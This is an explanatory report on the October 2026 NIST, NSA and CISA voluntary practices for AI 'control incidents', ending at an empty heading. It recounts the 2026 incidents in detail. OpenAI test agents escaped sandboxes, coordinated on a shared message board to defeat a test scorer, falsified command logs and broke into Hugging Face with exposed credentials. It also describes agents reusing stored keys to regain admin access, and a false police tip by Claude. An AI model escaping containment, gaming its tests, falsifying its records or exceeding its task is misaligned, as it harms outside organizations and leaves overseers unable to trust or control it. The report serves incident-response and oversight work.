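# AI "control incidents": the voluntary practices of NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026

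## What the agencies published, and the terms needed to read it

A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that breach the limits their operator set for the task or for human oversight. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and act on its own toward a goal, and the operator is the organization that runs it. Three US government agencies published this definition in October 2026, along with ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

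The three agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which works in signals intelligence and cybersecurity; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defense agency. Their document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), or Key Practices for short. NIST posted it on October 16, and the NSA announced it on October 20. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

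In a hypothetical case, a developer sets an agent a hacking exercise inside a closed test network, and the agent finds a way out and breaks into another company's server to look for the answer. This is a control incident because nobody directed the agent to the server and the task was limited to the test network. If the agent had read a web page where an attacker had planted the command to break in, the agencies would class the act as instructed, since they count direction from an adversary as instruction. If an engineer had found the way out and closed it just before the agent got there, the event would probably be a near-miss, the agencies' term for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

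The NSA's announcement (2026) gives similar examples, such as agents that get around network restrictions or move sensitive data to systems where it does not belong. Townsend's trade-press article, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026), uses the word "rogue", which suggests an agent with a purpose of its own. The definition does not require such a purpose, so an agent that misunderstands its task and bypasses a restriction to finish it can qualify.

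### The form of the document

The Key Practices are voluntary guidance. The header reads "Joint Cybersecurity Information", and the NSA calls the document a Cybersecurity Information Sheet. Its TLP:CLEAR label means that anyone may share it. The label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to tell recipients how widely they may share information.

This is version 1.0, and the agencies present it as early work. They describe methods in the area as "emerging" and expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. "Areas for Future Work" lists at least two things an incident team would want now: a system for scoring the severity of incidents, and advice on using AI systems to test the controls around critical systems by attacking them. The agencies write that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, so without a scoring system each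 organization has to set that threshold itself. Even so, Johnson judged the document to be the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models.

The agencies sort the ten practices into five stages.

| Stage | What each practice asks for |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents in place<br>2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
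| Detect | 3. Watch for activity that nobody expected<br>4. Check that the monitors work, and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit the unwanted activity and stop it |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve containment before agents run again |
| Report | 8. Work with those whom the incident affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Inform the public |

The stages follow the course of an incident, but the agencies want organizations to consult the practices continuously. Much of the work under "Prepare" has to happen before an agent starts running. The practices are broad, and the numbered items under them give the specifics. Practice 1 has ten items, from limiting what an agent can reach (item 1.1) to ordinary good engineering (item 1.10).

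### Who the practices are for

The Key Practices are primarily for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. A person who approves every step can stop an agent before it does damage. When a task takes several hours and thousands of steps, nobody is checking each one, and a capable agent can do a lot before anyone looks. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the practices especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

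The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, the organizations that use such agents after release. The practices are not aimed at everyday chatbots that answer questions, because these have few ways to act on anything and a person reads their output.

The NSA describes a wider audience in its announcement. It strongly encourages all organizations that use AI to adopt the practices, and it specifically mentions network defenders, including those who protect national security systems at the Department of War and its contractors. The narrower description fits the contents better. Under item 1.4, for instance, organizations should watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that rents a model over the internet does not hold the weights and could do little with that advice. It could still use other items,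 such as the one on giving an agent only the access its task requires.

### Agents, evaluations and sandboxes

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in software, which the agencies call scaffolding and others call a harness. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes out an action, and the scaffolding carries it out on a computer and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next action. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it. One system may contain many such loops, with additional software to divide work among sub-agents.

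A model's surroundings matter as much as the model because every action in the loop passes through the scaffolding, then the machine that hosts it, then the network. Johnson points out that an operator can place protections at each layer, to block unauthorized internet access or detect odd behavior. If the model's training fails to keep it within its task, one of the outer layers may still stop it.

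The agencies do not define "operator". During training and evaluation, the operator will usually be the developer, though it may be an outside testing firm. After release, it may be a customer. The relevant party in the definition of a control incident is whoever set the agent's task and limits.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. Developers run many evaluations before release, for example to learn whether a new model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They may have good reason to reduce the model's safeguards for such a test. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may turn down a hacking exercise, and its low score would then reflect the refusal rather than its skill. Someone who later got around the safeguards could still use that skill. So the tester switches off some of the protections, or uses a version of the model from before the developer added them.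 As a result, the model under test has fewer internal restraints than the one the public will use, and the tester may be asking it to carry out attacks.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, so that if the agent deletes files or breaks into machines, the damage stays inside. In practice, sandboxes often have outside connections, because some tasks need software from the internet or access to a shared service. The agencies allow for this. They recommend a strict list of permitted connections where possible, and a monitored gateway for whatever network access a task requires. They also advise operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities (item 1.8). A sandbox with a carelessly configured connection is therefore poorly suited to testing an agent that is skilled at hacking.

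Training needs the same care, although the word may suggest a model that passively absorbs text. Developers now train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring program rates the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A model in such a run is already acting through tools before anyone has finished testing it, so rules that began only at release would not cover this period. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published on September 28, less than three weeks before the Key Practices, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

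### Why the agencies write "super intelligence"

The title will confuse readers who know AI, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field. On September 23, Croxton noted in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that President Trump was trying to rename AI with an existing term of art. Six days later, Trump made the change official in an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

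The order directs federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, stresses that this changes the terminology but not the scope of existing law. The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which would cover a spam filter: a machine-based system that, for objectives that people define, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

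In the Key Practices, "SI agent" means an AI agent, whatever its capability, and "SI control incident" means an incident with an AI agent. The paper covers the agents that companies train and test today, although its title might suggest machines far cleverer than people. To single out strong systems, the agencies use terms such as "highly capable" or "cutting-edge".

Both vocabularies will remain in use for some time. Trump's order does not change older regulations, contracts or other documents, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal usage is mixed too. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found in December that the Department of Energy had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their descriptions. Anyone looking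 for federal guidance on agents now has to search for both terms.

The legal meaning could still change, though only Congress could enact a statutory definition. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the president's science and technology adviser had 60 days from the order, until late November, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the existing references to AI.

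### The two NIST documents underneath

The Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0 (CSF 2.0), is NIST's voluntary list of results that an organization's security work should achieve. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists the framework's six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each result has a code, and the agencies put these codes in square brackets after many of their items. For example, they cite PR.AA-05 beside their advice to limit an agent's access to what the task requires. "PR" stands for Protect, "AA" for the category on identity and access, and "05" for a result on managing permissions within that category. The agencies' "Prepare" stage covers Govern, Identify and Protect, and their next three stages are called Detect, Respond and Recover. They add a separate "Report" stage, whereas CSF 2.0 treats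 incident reporting as part of Respond. Some items, including the advice to give agents instructions that state the scope of the task (item 1.3), have no code, probably because conventional security tools such as firewalls don't need such instructions.

Special Publication 800-61, revision 3 (SP 800-61r3) is NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) dates the first edition to 2004 and lists revisions in 2012 and 2025. Revision 3 is a "Community Profile" of the CSF, meaning it applies the CSF's results to one group of users, in this case every organization's incident response team. The consultancy RockCyber, in its *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), argues that NIST wrote the previous revision with a human intruder in mind, someone who steals a password, moves through a network and leaves traces.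 The Key Practices build on revision 3 to address incidents caused by an organization's own agent. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work, along with new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

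## The agent incidents of 2026 that came before the practices

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Most of what the public knows about this comes from two long reports of August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by outside researchers. The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

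### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to break in and fetch a "flag", arbitrary data that serves as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

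The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI used here with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed.

Its persistence mattered because many of the tasks apparently had no solution. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent with an impossible task can give up or look for another way to score, and these agents rarely gave up.

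### The message board

The agents ran in separate sandboxes but got their software packages from one shared internal service. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages on that service, and within a few hours more than 50 others had found them and joined in. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had taken part by July 13. The participants exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

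Much of this traffic was about cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything, and they could probably have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never built. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work.

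The board was surprisingly well organized. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have got as far, even with a lot of time. But they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful.

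Agents also falsified records. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The known cases were small trials. Where the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. But investigators rely on the same transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that they missed subtler cases.

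### The break-in

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next day, the agents got Hugging Face's servers to release confidential data, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. Once they could run commands on one of the company's machines, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of its computers in less than 13 hours.

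About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly, even though their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents expected the attack to help the board's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

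OpenAI's report says the agents tried to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs. The second account fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal, and they could compute the flags without help.

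Neither account describes the agents as setting out to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took users' private datasets. Outside Hugging Face, they stored files in a stranger's account on another storage service and took over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

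### Nine days to detection

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed a security incident on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems. On July 20, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after the breach. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

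By then the attack had been over for a week, and OpenAI had not knowingly stopped it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice, which are the main subject of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first signs came during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files could not reach them and tried to break through to the internet. On May 12, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the shared package service in case another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which produced the first message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet and were creating a repository on Hugging Face with other people's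 credentials. Around that time, an internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July breach.

A month later, on June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the package service knocked it offline. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

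OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize at the time that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. The staff who handled the June alert did know about the board, so either the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it, or nobody recognized it as a reason to stop.

### The events of July 19 on OpenAI's own computers

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the breach came from different events. On July 19, agents in one sandbox took control of the machine it ran on and moved through the connected research systems. In a separate run that day, agents powered by another unreleased model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. From there they gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and obtained login tokens for several internal services.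 They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

That day, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not examine these events because their agreement with OpenAI covered only June 26 to July 13. The only public account of them therefore comes from OpenAI.

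The second run is probably the more worrying one for an incident team. Its agents used a different model and had no part in the original break-in, but they could continue from where the earlier agents had stopped, because ending a run does not remove what its agents have stored on shared systems.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI's responders stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since cut research systems off from most of the internet and put high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network control.

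OpenAI has also extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. The monitoring had previously concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents. The most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If the teams on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have changed the outcome of the June 27 alert.

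OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the company made this estimate itself, after learning the details of the incident. It also had alerts in June and July, and people there decided that the runs could continue.

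### RubyGems, the UK institute and Anthropic

More cases came out over the next few weeks. On September 11, Reuters reported that before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that the agents were under evaluation at the time and were trying to upload malicious software. Such an attack could reach many people because developers install these packages in their own programs. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention agents that used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions. These details surfaced after OpenAI had published its technical report, so even the operator's long account was incomplete.

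The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described this incident, and another involving the AI security testing company Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. Outside testers therefore have to prepare for such events as well as developers. They run the same capable models, often on hacking tasks, and need a secure sandbox and someone to monitor it.

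Anthropic's report followed on October 9, a week before NIST posted the Key Practices. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

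In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. It took two months for the incident to come to light and reach the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Unlike the Hugging Face breach, this incident did not require the agent to break into anything, and a false tip is hard to spot with tools that look for intrusions. The incident could still count as a control incident, because the agencies' definition is broad enough to include unauthorized contact with outsiders.

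Google and Meta had incidents as well. Johnson links to a Wall Street Journal story about Google's Gemini hacking three companies, and to an August 8 NPR story about a Meta model breaching an outside firm during security testing after a sandbox error.

### How far the evidence goes

These cases show that agents in 2026 could break into a real company's production systems when nobody had told them to, and that a leading developer could take more than a week to find out. One well-documented case is enough to prove both points, but the cases provide very little evidence of how often this happens.

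The public mostly hears about incidents that a company noticed and chose to disclose. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants the companies to log them systematically. According to Johnson, researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Nobody has published the total number of agent runs, so the rate of incidents can't be calculated. Ranking the companies by how many incidents they have reported would also be unreliable, since the company that reported the most may just have looked hardest.

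The incidents people notice are also unlikely to be typical. OpenAI discovered the July 4 compromise because the agents had crashed a service. Hugging Face had staff who could recognize and investigate an intrusion. If an agent does something less noticeable to a smaller organization, it may never be reported, as nearly happened with the false police tip.

The 700 attackers in the Hugging Face figures are closer to one failure that spread than to 700 separate failures, because the agents were reading the same message board and most of them joined an attack already under way. Most of the activity also came from a single unreleased model, on a test with broken tasks and reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the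 company's commercial products. Those results are a reason not to apply the July figures to the agents that customers use, but they are less reassuring about training, where the May incident started with a spreadsheet.

The outside investigation had its own limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information. The investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they flag in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their findings, and the report includes plenty that embarrasses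 OpenAI. The inquiry was cooperative, with agreed boundaries, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

### Whether the incidents prompted the practices

NIST, NSA and CISA do not tie the Key Practices to any particular case. Their introduction refers to "these incidents" in general terms, and the NSA's announcement gives the "escalating use" of the technology as the reason to prepare. Neither text names a company or an event. The connection between the guidance and the summer's escapes comes from Johnson's article, which presents them side by side.

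NIST was also working on AI incidents before the July breach. On May 14 it held a workshop on managing them, with more than 400 participants. NIST gives a federal directive, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as the motive for its report on the event. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation dated the day of the workshop, quotes the plan's call to build AI into existing incident-response doctrine. Some federal guidance on AI incidents was therefore likely even without the Hugging Face breach.

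The content, though, suggests that the summer's incidents influenced the practices. The May workshop covered a wide field, including attacks on AI systems and misuse by people. The Key Practices concentrate on agents that act without instruction during training and evaluation, which is when OpenAI's incidents happened. Item 1.2 advises operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, to prevent unauthorized coordination, and item 1.4 advises them to look for unauthorized communication across internal and external systems. Both items recall the message board. The link is an inference from timing and content, and the agencies have not confirmed it. NIST was probably already considering guidance on AI incidents, and the summer's events led it to narrow the subject and move faster.

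## What NIST, the NSA and CISA each contribute

None of the three agencies that wrote the Key Practices regulates AI developers. NIST tests companies' models with the companies' consent. The NSA knows how skilled attackers get into networks and what they do there. CISA collects reports of cyber incidents and advises the affected organizations.

### NIST and its testing center

Within NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) wrote the practices. NIST set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. That June, according to a presentation by NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had taken its third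 name, CAISSI, in line with Trump's order to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

The institute's purpose changed with its first renaming. Its job had been to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI. Lutnick wanted a place where companies could have their models checked, but he said in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The new center also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

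The second renaming seems to have changed little besides the wording. The mandate on NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely matches the 2025 version that ETCentric reproduces. CAISSI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

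CAISI's main asset is its access to models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI became the first developers to agree to give the institute their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. The center therefore tests models in much the same condition as those that escaped at OpenAI in July, so the advice to evaluators also applies to its own tests.

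This access depends on each company's consent. Neither announcement mentions Meta, one of the companies that had an incident that summer. Access to a model is also very different from access to a company's logs. NIST writes that the agreements support information-sharing, but mentions no duty to report what happens in a developer's own training runs and tests. OpenAI had been a partner since 2024, and OpenAI itself took nine days to discover the July breach. More government testing of models would probably not have revealed it sooner.

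The center has relevant experience with agents, including research on how they cheat in evaluations. Such cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face. The center also evaluates Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's news list shows it moving on to a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", roughly how much an AI system adds to what a person can do. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

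NIST's expertise in incident response is in a different unit, the Information Technology Laboratory, where Nelson works on SP 800-61. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) showed the laboratory and the center as separate parts of its AI work. The Key Practices name only the center as an author, though they rely heavily on the laboratory's documents. Neither unit can order a company to follow its advice.

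### The NSA's security center

The Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) writes the NSA's guidance. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it as the AI Security Center in September 2023, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. It brought together the NSA's existing work on AI security. The NSA still called it the Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC) in its news list in May 2025, when the center published joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI. The NSA's official page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, now uses the new name.

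SISC serves the agencies that run national security systems (the government computers used for intelligence, military command and classified information) and the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the military). It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. SISC invites industry, national laboratories and universities to become partners.

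The NSA specializes in attackers, particularly foreign ones, and promises a "hacker mindset" and defenses informed by intelligence. It defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and most of its explanation concerns digital attacks and theft. Intelligence about a foreign hacking group is of little use in a control incident, because no such group is behind it, but knowledge of hacking methods is still useful. The July agents used exposed credentials, gained administrator access and moved between machines, much as human intruders do, so a defender who knows these steps can look for them in either case.

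A 2022 presidential memorandum authorized the NSA to issue binding directives to agencies that run national security systems, but the NSA has no comparable authority over AI companies in general, including over their training runs. It can work through NIST to get access to models. NIST's CAISI has agreements that allow tests in classified environments, and experts from across the government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA and CISA were both among the taskforce's first members in November 2024.

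The NSA's announcement addresses a wider audience than the document does, probably because the center serves defense contractors. Few of them train advanced models, but many may soon be running agents on networks that hold sensitive military data.

### CISA's earlier work on AI incidents

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water. It was working on AI incidents before NIST or the NSA published anything comparable to the Key Practices. It began by using the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies, to run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical emergency.

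CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises meant to find out what companies could share about an AI incident and how they would respond to one. In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. It published the finished version, a guide to voluntary information sharing, in January 2025.

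The playbook treats the AI system as the target. It defines an AI incident, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, as an event that unlawfully jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. Stealing a model's weights is one example. The Hugging Face breach fits this definition poorly because the AI was the intruder and the main damage was to another company's servers. Nelson notes that the definition also leaves out the use of AI to deceive people, for example in more convincing phishing.

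CISA extended its guidance to agents in May 2026 with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, another joint publication. As its title indicates, it concerns organizations that adopt agents as a service. These organizations can decide which accounts and data an agent may reach, but they don't train the model and usually can't see what happened during the developer's tests. The Key Practices cover that earlier period.

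Of the three agencies, CISA is closest to having a legal power that could apply to private AI companies after an incident. It can already issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will also require private companies in critical sectors to report cyber incidents once CISA has a final rule in place. That rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Whether a given AI developer has to report will depend on the final text. Even a broad rule might not cover a control incident that involves no breach of a computer system, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

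CISA has expanded its incident reporting form to collect details based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. The catalogue suits a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would be less helpful for an agent that makes an unauthorized payment with a valid account.

### From the AI Action Plan to the Key Practices

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked for federal work on AI incidents because it worried that AI systems might fail and disrupt critical services or infrastructure. The request covered both government and business.

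The plan gave NIST, including CAISI, the lead on part of this work. In the text quoted by Raunak and Cihon, NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to account for AI in standards, response frameworks and the capabilities of incident response teams. The plan mentions "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a site. It separately called for changes to CISA's response playbooks, which federal agencies follow. The passages that Raunak and Cihon quote do not cover agents that escape during training.

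NIST's main consultation was its workshop of May 14, 2026. NIST's event page lists one session on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. Speakers at the first came from the security companies CrowdStrike and Zenity and from Amazon's cloud business. A panel discussed how responsibilities are divided when agents are involved. The panelists included Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's agents broke into two months later.

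The published list of speakers includes a crisis-response specialist from Google and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers. It includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, the NSA or CISA, though some of their staff may have been in the audience. CISA's influence shows in the slides, where NIST used the definition from CISA's playbook.

Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. In the first, AI is the object, as when someone steals a model or poisons its training data. In the second, AI is the subject, and its misuse or malfunction harms someone. They planned to address the two separately, by updating cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI and by developing recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety.

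The Key Practices fit neither stream exactly. Their subject comes from the second, since the AI system causes the problem, but many of their methods come from the first. They also drop the requirement of harm in the working definition of the second category, so a control incident need not affect anyone outside the organization. This makes the new term more useful for prevention. When an agent takes over its developer's package service, as happened at OpenAI in early July, that is a serious warning even if no outsider has been harmed yet.

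NIST announced its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621 (IR 8621), on November 2, more than two weeks after posting the joint Key Practices. The Key Practices were therefore not based on the published report, although the center already knew what participants had told it in May. The report records participants' views on current practice, existing guidelines and the gaps in them. By November, NIST was describing the second category as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The category's title in May did not include "unintended actions", which NIST may have added because of the summer's incidents.

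### Who would take charge

Item 1.4 best shows the benefit of the agencies writing together. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organizations to look for "persistence mechanisms", network defenders' term for the ways an intruder keeps access to a system, and to pay particular attention to channels for copying model weights. A machine-learning team might not know about persistence mechanisms, and a conventional security team might overlook the copying of weights. The agencies do not say who wrote which item, but their combined experience covers both dangers.

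A single text also saves developers from reconciling three sets of advice, and it reaches three audiences that may not read the same publications. The NSA and CISA had already issued joint guidance with Australia's cyber agency in December 2025, on using AI in the systems that control industrial equipment. The Key Practices include NIST's model-testing center as an author and name no foreign authors.

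It is much less clear who would act in an emergency. Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a defense contractor. CAISI may have tested the model, the NSA serves the contractor, and CISA collects reports of cyber incidents. All three would have a reason to be involved, but their mandates do not settle which should lead. The Key Practices ask organizations to notify the government, but a company with an agent loose on someone else's network needs to know quickly whom to call and what that agency can do.

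The Frontier Model Forum's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information-sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. The three agencies are well placed for information-sharing, but incident reporting requires somebody to designate the authority and decide which incidents qualify. NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, but its summary of that work does not mention the division of labor between agencies.

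None of the three agencies has an established role as the public investigator of control incidents. Staff from METR and Redwood Research conducted the outside inquiry into the July breach under an agreement with OpenAI. Johnson reports that critics think the leading developers rely too much on a few such little-known organizations and ask why they don't use established incident-response firms. A larger firm might bring more staff, but it would still need the company's permission to see the logs. Johnson also links to coverage of a bill that would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. That body could become the public investigator if Congress gave it the power to demand evidence.

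## What counts as a control incident

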